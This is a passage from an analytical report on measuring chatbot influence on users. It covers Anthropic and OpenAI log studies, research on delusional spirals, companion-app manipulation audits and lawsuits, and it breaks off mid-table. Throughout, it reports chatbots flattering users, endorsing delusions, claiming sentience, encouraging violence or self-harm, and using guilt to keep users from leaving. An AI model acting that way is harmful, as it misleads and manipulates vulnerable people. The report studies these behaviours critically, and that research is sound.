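Sharma and colleagues also graded 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The positive share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average for conversations with signs of actualised action distortion, such as a regretted message.

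The researchers suggest that a chatbot can distort people's picture of reality without their noticing. This is plausible, but the contrast in ratings between false beliefs and regretted actions comes partly from the definitions. The grader identified action distortion largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice will naturally rate it badly. It identified reality distortion by signs that the user believed or acted on something false, which doesn't require regret. A user who later realized the belief was false might never return to change the rating.

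The study also reports low ratings for actualised distortion of value judgments. That result deserves little weight, because the researchers could not find a single clear example while developing the classifier.

The researchers found that users rated flagged conversations higher within each topic. The difference is therefore hard to explain by topic alone, even though people asking about relationships might rate more generously than people whose code has just failed. The researchers can't tell whether users liked the agreement or simply a long and attentive conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

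A further test compared each topic's monthly popularity with how often it produced distortion potential. The two rose together in mental health conversations (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match) and moved in opposite directions in software development (−0.92). This is weak evidence that users prefer conversations with distortion potential, because each correlation rests on about 14 monthly figures and distortion potential was rising in the feedback data generally, for unknown reasons. Any topic that was also becoming more popular would therefore show a positive correlation.

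Ratings matter beyond the individual conversation because companies have used them in training. A preference model learns from people's choices to score chatbot replies, and developers train the chatbot to earn higher scores. If users rate distorting replies highly, a preference model might learn to score them highly too.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented conversations designed to elicit bad replies from a chatbot. They generated 32 replies to each and checked whether picking the ones that Anthropic's preference model scored highest would increase the share that supported distortion. It made little difference, so the model's scores didn't discourage distortion, but they also didn't favor it as strongly as users' thumbs-up ratings would suggest.

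One published example shows how little it could take for a reply to count as disempowering. A tired user who had not eaten all day asked the chatbot to "just decide for me" what to do next. One reply told the user to stop working and eat, and the other gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The grader counted the first reply as disempowering, though many people in that position would have found it kind. The preference model scored the first reply at 0.838 and the second at −0.139.

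Measuring users' mood has a similar weakness to counting their ratings. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes an earlier study that drew on about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. In conversations involving coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice, the researchers compared the tone of each user's first three messages with the last three. People ended slightly more positive than they began, and large swings in either direction were uncommon. This is mildly reassuring about distress, but the method would also count it as an improvement if a user felt relieved because Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory.

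### Sycophancy in personal advice

Researchers at Anthropic measured sycophancy more directly in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). They took one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

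A second classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Because relationships came up much more often than spirituality, they accounted for the most sycophantic conversations, roughly 1,130 of 3,390.

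Typically, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Claude could easily take the user's side in the inheritance dispute, because it hears nothing from the brother and gets every detail from someone who is angry with him.

Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the rest. Anthropic says Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure. Suppose Claude first suggests that the brother may have a fair claim, the user objects, and Claude drops the point. The user has then changed Claude's response, and their own belief now seems to have withstood an outside opinion.

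Claude probably does give way under pressure, but the doubling may overstate how much. One of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude held its position when challenged. Claude can only fail that criterion in conversations with pushback, so those conversations have an extra way to be marked as sycophantic. Pushback was also more common in relationship conversations (21%, against an average of 15%), which may invite flattery for other reasons. The figures don't separate these explanations.

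The transcripts also don't show how the flattery affected people. Anthropic acknowledges that they can't reveal whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of cases, people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. Others said they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Friends who hear one side of a quarrel often take that side too, so zero may not be the right baseline for Claude's 25%. Anthropic has since trained newer models to avoid this behaviour, and they did better when it tested them on old conversations.

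More recent figures suggest that handing tasks to a chatbot is a poor warning sign on its own. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers, a Stanford University team studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May. In over half of them, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Yet people set the direction in nearly three-quarters, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. By comparison, Sharma and colleagues used a grader and found moderate or severe action distortion in only 0.9% of conversations.

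### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They cover three categories:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

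The suicide figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

The Australian Psychological Society applied these percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and arrived at 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in the suicide category. OpenAI states that the categories overlap, so they can't simply be added up. The technology site The Decoder wrote in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* that about three million people a week were at risk because they saw the chatbot as a real friend. That is roughly the sum of all three categories, but only one of them, about 1.2 million people, concerns attachment.

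OpenAI says the numbers are initial estimates that may change materially. It set its detection system to catch a useful share of the real cases and accepted that this would produce some false alarms. The system may also have missed cases. In a May 2026 update, OpenAI said that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or hidden in ordinary conversations.

These figures describe users, and none shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without any chatbot, and some of them will write to one about it. The figure for emotional attachment is more relevant to influence, since it would rise if a chatbot encouraged people to depend on it. But it would also rise if more lonely people used the product.

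Judging ChatGPT's influence on these people requires knowing how often it answers them badly. OpenAI reports that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced undesirable responses in real use by 65% for conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it doesn't give the rates before or after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, a tenfold difference in how often 560,000 people would still get bad answers.

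On OpenAI's test of difficult mental health conversations, the new version of ChatGPT behaved as intended in 92% of cases, up from 27% for the previous version. The company selected those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. What counts as a good answer is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

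### Why the companies' rates cannot be ranked

The published rates range from 0.01% to 38%, mostly because they count different things out of different totals.

| Source | What was counted | Out of | Result | Distance from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | All sampled conversations | 0.076% | Fairly close: covers false or overconfident claims, but not their purpose or effect |
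| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of actualised action distortion, such as regret | All sampled conversations | 0.018% | Medium: suggests an effect, but not that the influence was unfair |
| Anthropic, guidance study | Sycophantic behaviour by Claude | Conversations seeking personal guidance | 9% | Fairly close: agreement that could mislead, with no sign of a hidden goal |
| Anthropic, support study | Change in the tone of the user's messages | Longer supportive conversations | Slightly more positive | Far: people can feel better after being misled |
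| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment | Weekly users | 0.15% | Medium: could result from manipulation or from ordinary use |
| OpenAI | Signs of psychosis or mania; of suicidal planning | Weekly users | 0.07%; 0.15% | Far: describes the user's condition, not the chatbot's conduct |

Even within one company, a rate can depend heavily on which conversations are included in the total. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, and severe reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. The roughly 3,390 sycophancy cases are 0.53% of the 639,000 conversations that the researchers started with. That is close to the 0.48% of conversations that Sharma and colleagues' grader rated moderate or severe for reality distortion. The two studies measured different behaviour, so the match may be a coincidence, but most of the apparent gap between 9% and 0.076% comes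 from the totals and the choice of severity level.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare because a rate per user is usually higher than a rate per conversation or message. OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania is seven times as high for weekly users as for messages, because a user counts after showing signs only once. Anthropic's figure of one severely vulnerable user in every 300 Claude conversations doesn't mean that Claude's users are worse off than ChatGPT's, because Anthropic's category also includes people facing domestic abuse, bereavement or the loss of their home.

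Anthropic's samples are also weak evidence of how the cases are spread among users. The support study found no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any category, and Anthropic concluded that a few heavy users were not driving its results. But a random sample includes only a fraction of each person's conversations. If it included one conversation in 500, users with 50 conversations each who appeared at all would appear about 1.05 times on average. A low number of conversations per user in the sample is therefore compatible with very heavy use by a few people.

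Differences in what people use chatbots for would skew a ranking even if every company counted the same way. Two chatbots could behave identically, with distortion potential in 8% of relationship conversations and 0.5% of all others, and still have different overall rates. If relationships made up 5% of conversations with one chatbot, which is popular with programmers, and 20% with the other, the overall rates would be about 0.9% and 2%.

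First chatbot: 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.875%

Second chatbot: 0.20 × 8% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 2.0%

The second chatbot would look more than twice as bad, even though it treats every user the same way. Claude is more like the first, because software development makes up about 40% of its use.

Claude's rates aren't reliable estimates for other companies' chatbots, because models behave differently and attract different users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This conveys the scale, but it assumes that Claude's rate holds elsewhere, and the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between providers. Models also change quickly, so a rate from December 2025 describes models that people may no longer be using.

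A fair comparison would have to apply the same grader and severity levels to random samples from the same weeks, compare conversations on the same topics, and report results per user as well as per conversation. Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions so that other companies can use them on their own logs.

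## What do conversation logs show when users, courts or researchers supply them?

Anthropic and OpenAI published rates from their logs but not the conversations behind them. ChatGPT users, however, can download their history, and some have given it to researchers, journalists or lawyers. They can read every word, which Sharma and colleagues could not do at Anthropic, but they see only the conversations that somebody chose to hand over or make public.

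### Nineteen people who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some answered a survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

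About half of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories, and about half discussed at length whether AI is sentient. One came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another fell in love with a screenplay character after the chatbot, playing that character, produced love letters. A third person, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

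The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, and the researchers counted scores above a cutoff. To test the model, they had three people label each of 560 messages. The model's agreement with the majority was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.566), and the people agreed with one another only slightly more (0.613 on a related measure).

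Half of those 560 messages were drawn from ones the model had already flagged. On the other half, chosen at random, its kappa fell to 0.448, and people confirmed only 19 of its 49 flags. Accuracy also varied greatly between codes, as the last column of this table shows. The rates are averages across the 19 people.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
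| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for sentience is fairly reliable, and claims of sentience appeared in 18 of the 19 logs. The 37.5% figure for grand significance is unreliable. If people would confirm only four in every thirteen flags across the logs, the true rate would be closer to 12%. Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their own messages, about half the chatbots' rate.

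The paper gives the overall share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 80% in its introduction but more than 70% in the caption of the chart comparing the categories. Even the lower figure is hard to interpret, because the category includes messages that merely summarise what the user said, which a good listener also does.

### Replies to suicidal and violent statements

Two of the researchers checked by hand every user message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, then looked at what the chatbot did in the next three messages.

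After suicidal statements, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent statements, it encouraged violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%, according to the paper's chart. The main text gives 17% for encouraging violence. This is probably a mix-up, since it matches the chart's figure for discouraging violence and the introduction also puts encouragement at "a third".

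Neither version is precise. The researchers checked the users' statements by hand but relied on the model to label the replies. In the validation test, people confirmed only three of the model's ten flags for encouraging violence, and three of ten for encouraging self-harm. The statements also came from very few people, with only two participants making five or more violent statements and only three making five or more suicidal ones.

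The individual cases are stronger evidence than the percentages, because readers can see that something went badly wrong without relying on a classifier. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and that if he still wanted to "burn them" he should do it with her beside him.

### Do romantic messages keep people talking?

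Moore and colleagues also found that messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, came before much longer stretches of conversation. For each code, they fitted this regression to individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

The code is 1 if the message contains the theme and 0 if not, so e^β₁ is the ratio of the remaining conversation length with the theme to the length without it. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest and above 1.5 for chatbots' claims of sentience. According to the paper's conclusion, such themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

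The regression can't show that, because it controls only for how far through the conversation a message comes. Halfway through, 20 messages remain in a 40-message conversation and 200 in a 400-message one, so the regression in effect compares the total lengths of conversations with and without romance. If romance appears mostly in long conversations, more messages will follow romantic ones even if romance doesn't prolong the conversation.

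It also mixes different people together. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of messages in the average participant's log, but in roughly a fifth of all chatbot messages in the collection. Romance was therefore concentrated among the people with the most messages, and two of the 19 participants supplied 48% of the total. Someone already attached to a chatbot might declare love and keep returning to the same conversation, perhaps to preserve the chatbot's personality, which several participants worried about losing.

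A better test would take conversations by the same person that had reached, say, their hundredth message, and compare those with a romantic message at that point to those without one. This would control for differences between people, but not for differences in the person's mood at the time. Moore and colleagues do say elsewhere in the paper that their results are correlations.

### What a whole history adds

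One participant in Moore and colleagues' study began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into each new conversation. If each transcript were graded separately, as in the Claude study, the career advice would look harmless, and the second participant's later conversations would each seem to start with a companion already in place.

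The histories also show the order in which ideas appear. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 people from the same research project to study whether users and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades as the conversation goes on. They estimated the strength and duration of the user's effect on the chatbot separately from the chatbot's effect on the user.

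The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, halving about every half turn. The chatbot's influence on the user started weaker and took 0.8 turns to halve. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages took 2.5 turns to halve and was the largest on average. On this account, a user brings in a delusion and the chatbot keeps it going, mainly by staying consistent with what it has already said. The model fitted the data much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from it.

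Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction doesn't prove cause, since a confounder such as a week without sleep could produce the same link. The labels may also have created some of the link. The grader saw the three previous messages when labelling each one, so a delusional reply could have made the user's next message look delusional as well. (DelusionEval, a test for chatbots, uses similar transcripts.)

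Even these histories are incomplete. Five of the 19 logs consist of a single conversation, and Moore and colleagues had no medical records.

### Why a sample chosen for harm gives no prevalence

Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the fact that every participant had delusional conversations doesn't show how common such conversations are. Suppose a million people hear a chatbot claim to be sentient. A study of 19 harmed people could find such claims in nearly every log whether 100 or 100,000 of the million came to harm.

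The sample also can't show what makes a conversation dangerous, because it has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. The researchers point out that many of their codes also apply to ordinary conversations. Only four participants gave demographic details, so the study can't show which people are most at risk either.

People who still believe what the chatbot told them are probably missing from the logs that users supply, because they have no reason to report harm. In the Claude logs, most users in one group who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret. Members of the Human Line Project, by contrast, have usually come to see their experience as harmful. One told Michigan Public (2026) that he had "thought" he was communicating with a digital god.

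The participants gave informed consent. The researchers removed identifying details and will not publish the full transcripts, so other scientists can check the labels and calculations but not the conversations.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked for manipulation itself rather than related signs such as sycophancy. They studied how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. They counted a reply as manipulative if it used guilt, curiosity or similar pressure to keep the person from leaving. Researchers can judge this from the words and their timing, without knowing anyone's motive.

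The researchers had GPT-4o write the user's side of each conversation, so the "1,200 real farewells" described in the paper's abstract involved no real users. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each of six apps. Two of the researchers then labelled the replies, with very high agreement.

Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 37.4% were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced none, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

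This is good evidence that popular apps produced such messages, even to new users, but it doesn't show that the companies designed the apps to do so. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive reply might come from a character someone wrote to be possessive. The researchers say they don't know whether the behaviour comes from instructions, training or something else.

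The only data from ordinary users came from a preliminary study of whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They did so in 11.5% of 20,810 Flourish conversations and 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If people said goodbye as often on the other five apps, and got manipulative replies to their goodbyes at the average rate, about 4% to 9% of conversations would contain such a reply. This is a rough guess, because the apps attract different users.

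To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 paid participants chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. They randomly assigned which type of reply each participant received. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
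| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Every tactic increased engagement. The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times, though the averages in the table give nearly 16. That effect amounted to about three more messages and 80 more seconds. The tactics did not increase participants' enjoyment, and their answers suggested that they kept writing out of curiosity and anger. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

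Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is much stronger evidence of an effect than the regression on romantic messages. But the participants hadn't decided for themselves to leave, so the experiment doesn't cover someone who might ignore the chatbot because they need to sleep, or someone lonely who might stay for hours. The researchers also counted a polite "what is it?" as engagement, although most people would ask a friend the same thing.

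In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined receiving it. They found all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral reply. Yet the most effective tactic, the promise of "one more thing", made them no more likely to say they would quit the app. A company that tracked only engagement and complaints could mistake the tactic for a success.

Companies could look for the same pattern in their own logs by finding goodbyes and checking the replies. They could also measure how long real users stayed, which was not possible in the audit.

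### Paid donors and free chatbots

Logs from people who have not reported harm are better for studying ordinary use. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people $5 each to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them with explicit consent. The donors had written most of the conversations before they knew of the study, so being observed is unlikely to have changed what they said.

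The 138,000 conversations run from December 2022 to January 2026. Over that period, the share in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%. This could mean that ChatGPT increasingly steers people, though accepting an offer of further explanation is hardly manipulation. The rise could also reflect longer conversations, which give users more chances to accept a suggestion.

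The sample leaves out light users, since donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. It also leaves out people who don't do paid online studies, and half of the donors lived in the United States. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes another project, which collected histories from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. They too gave consent, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that they received more than the local minimum wage. Both papers use the histories to study privacy, but the same data could help show whether influence differs between countries.

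Willingness to donate chats can be related to harm. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, 237 participants donated their chats. People were more likely to donate if they had lower well-being, were single or disclosed more about themselves. More intensive users were less likely to donate. A simple average over donated chats would therefore overrepresent unhappy people and underrepresent heavy use. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured but could not adjust for the content of chats that people withheld. Donors could also remove sensitive passages.

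*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that only 767 of the 2,884 established ChatGPT users eligible for an earlier study completed it and donated their histories. When researchers later invited those donors back, the consent form said that their answers might be connected to "prior research records" but did not specifically mention the ChatGPT histories. People who donate their histories once may not expect later studies to use them.

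WildChat, the public collection that other researchers used to test privacy tools, is much larger. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models on a website and recorded the conversations. According to *WildChat* (2024), users needed no account but had to agree to the collection and sharing of their data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that they had to consent twice. The creators removed personal details, then removed more after other researchers pointed out some they had missed.

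The consent is unusually clear, but it makes the conversations less typical, because people who know strangers will read their chats may hold back. However, *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that free, anonymous access may attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests. Nobody knows the users' ages or genders. People who want a private, lasting relationship with a chatbot also have good reason to use another service.

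WildChat is also poor at showing influence over time. Karnam and colleagues found that about 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation, and just 837 met their study's activity requirements. Even these counts are uncertain, because WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in traffic in the later data, so it used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid activity that was mostly not real conversation. A person who talked about a family dispute every evening for four months would be easy to miss in WildChat, or might appear as several people.

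### Chats that became public through shared links

The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public by creating a link to share them, and that the Internet Archive had preserved. The users had chosen to share their chats with someone, but some may not have known that the chats would stay publicly available, according to the Post's account on Slashdot. Their consent was therefore much weaker than that of the users in WildChat.

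The Post found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* took this as evidence of major sycophancy problems, citing about 17,500 examples of replies that began with words like "yes" or "correct". But "yes" is often the right answer, so showing sycophancy would require checking how often ChatGPT agreed with false claims or bad plans.

The Wall Street Journal searched 96,000 shared transcripts for delusional conversations. Its reporters read more than 100 unusually long ones and found dozens with delusional features, according to Slashdot. Users had chosen which chats to share and the reporters had picked unusually long ones, so the sample was not random, although Landymore's *Crazy Train* called the collection a "random assortment". The result shows that such conversations were not confined to people who joined support groups or went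 to court. It can't be used to estimate how common they are on ChatGPT, because the reporters read only a small part of the shared chats and had no access to unshared ones.

Some people give their logs directly to reporters. Micky Small, a writer, shared hundreds of pages of her ChatGPT conversations with CBS News. In them, the chatbot told her that she had lived thousands of past lives and was at least 12,000 years old. Small already believed in past lives. The logs show that the chatbot supplied many of the details, but they don't show how far her beliefs would have gone without it.

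### Chats as evidence in court

The best-known court case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and used his ChatGPT history as evidence. According to their complaint, quoted by Tech Policy Press, he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

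In a November 2025 filing reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), however, OpenAI said that a full reading of the same history showed ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

These figures can all be correct. The count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT doesn't separate harmful replies from appeals to call a crisis line, so some may come from the referrals that OpenAI cites. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out influence either, since a chatbot can make an existing danger worse. DW reports that in the published portions ChatGPT partly advised him against confiding in another person. That is more troubling than the number of mentions, because it could have kept him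 from getting help.

The flags are the most unusual part of this evidence. A downloaded chat history shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, while the complaint also describes what OpenAI's safety systems detected at the time. Lawsuits can reveal such records, but each side chooses what to quote, and the public rarely sees the whole history. In a case like this one, the user can no longer consent to the messages being published.

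Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and then helped her plan to murder him. These are allegations, and they come from the most extreme cases. Court records will not include people whose harm was milder, whose families can't open their accounts or whose lawyers saw little chance of winning.

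## Why can a transcript not show that the AI changed someone's mind?

A transcript can show that someone believed something new by the end of a conversation, but not what the same person would have come to believe over the same period without the chatbot. Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI read the same messages and disagree about how those messages affected him. More messages would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

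### Two outcomes, and at most one on record

Statisticians define a causal effect as the difference between two outcomes for one person. If Y(1) is what happens when the person uses the chatbot and Y(0) is what happens when they don't, then:

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The chatbot had no effect if the person in the inheritance dispute would have stopped speaking to their brother anyway, but it caused the break if they would otherwise have made peace. The transcript could be identical in both cases, and it often doesn't include Y(1), which is what the person did after talking to the chatbot.

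Y(0) also depends on what would have taken the chatbot's place, and Anthropic concedes that the transcripts in its guidance study can't show this. Claude's agreement may have changed very little if this user would otherwise have talked to a cousin who also dislikes the brother, but it could have done a lot of damage if the user would otherwise have talked to a lawyer who asked to see the will.

What people say during a chat is a poor guide to what they do afterwards. In the field experiment *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked to Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. In many of the conversations, users reflected on their behaviour and expressed willingness to change. But the researchers had also randomly assigned some consenting users to a control group that did not talk to a chatbot, and they tracked what both groups posted later. They found no significant difference between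 the groups in any outcome, including how toxic people's comments were and whether moderators acted against them in the following month. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but anyone reading only the transcripts would probably have expected a large one.

### An invented example

Researchers can't tell from a log what a person would have believed without the AI, so they compare different people, such as heavy and light users. The invented numbers below show how this comparison can mislead.

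Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 are lonely. Among the lonely users, 50% are heavy users, compared with 10% of the others. However much they use the chatbot, 20% of the lonely users and 2% of the others become emotionally dependent on it.

| | Heavy users | Dependent heavy users | Light users | Dependent light users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Not lonely | 800 | 16 | 7,200 | 144 |
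| All | 1,800 | 216 (12%) | 8,200 | 344 (4.2%) |

Dependence is nearly three times as common among heavy users, even though heavy use has no effect on anyone. If the company limited everyone to ten minutes a day, it would not prevent a single case. The gap between the groups has two parts:

observed gap = effect on heavy users + gap that would have existed anyway

In the example, heavy use causes none of the observed gap of 7.8 percentage points. A log gives only the size of the gap, which could be the same in a population where heavy use causes all of the extra dependence.

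The false gap disappears if researchers compare lonely users only with other lonely users, but they need to know who is lonely. Suppose a classifier flags half of the lonely users and no one else. Among the users it doesn't flag, 8.9% of heavy users and 3.2% of light users are dependent, so adjusting for the classifier's labels removes only about a third of the false gap. Researchers who control for loneliness with a weak measure can easily mistake the remaining gap for an effect.

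### The rise in Claude's feedback data in 2025

Comparisons over time have similar problems. In the user feedback that Sharma and colleagues graded, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Signs of actual distortion also became more common that summer, then declined toward the end of the period.

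The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so one explanation is that the new models were worse. But the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping on release, and the researchers conclude that the release can't fully explain them. A gradual climb doesn't rule out the new models as a cause, because people may take weeks to discover what a new model will go along with, and a new model may attract different users.

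The rates may also have risen because people began to talk about different things. The six riskiest topics took up a growing share of the feedback, but the rates also rose within those topics, so a shift from one topic to another can't fully explain the increase. Changes in what people discussed within each topic could still explain all of it, since "relationships" covers both choosing an anniversary present and deciding whether to leave a violent partner.

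The users may have changed too, since signs of vulnerability became much more common in the feedback. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives were getting steadily harder, but they can't tell whether users had become more willing to talk about their troubles or whether more troubled users had started leaving feedback. Either change would raise the figures even if Claude treated everyone as before.

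Finally, the rise may come from a drop in unrelated complaints. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, and 50 of them have disempowerment potential. If better models then prevent 300 complaints about problems such as broken code, the same 50 conversations make up 7.1% of the feedback instead of 5%. Anthropic could check for this by reporting flagged feedback per million conversations on Claude, instead of as a share of all feedback.

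The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause, and their data don't support doing so. Comparing users of the old and new models in the same week would rule out some of these explanations, but only if the users hadn't chosen which model to talk to.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the user's by keeping the user's words fixed. In a replay, they give a model part of a logged conversation and grade what it writes next.

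Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on conversations that people had shared through the feedback button and in which older Claude models had been sycophantic. The new models read the older models' replies as their own, which makes the test harder because Claude tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 explained that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

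Anthropic had trained the new models on invented relationship conversations to reduce sycophancy, but it makes no causal claim about how much this training helped, because many other things changed between the models and it had no version of Opus 4.7 without the new training to compare. A transcript has the same limitation, since it doesn't show what the person would have thought without the AI. A company can at least train a second model for comparison, but nobody can repeat a person's year without the AI.

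Replays can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a model randomly flatters the user in half of its replies to a certain question. If researchers keep only the conversations in which it did so, 100% of the original replies are flattering, but rerunning the same model would produce flattery in only about 50%. A fair test has to rerun the old model as well.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on transcripts from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. The researchers selected 677 stretches of conversation, 589 of them unique, with an average of about 19 messages each. For every message from the user, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. GPT-5.1 graded the reply for behaviour such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then discarded the reply and went back to the original transcript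 for the next one.

| Share of replies with the behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
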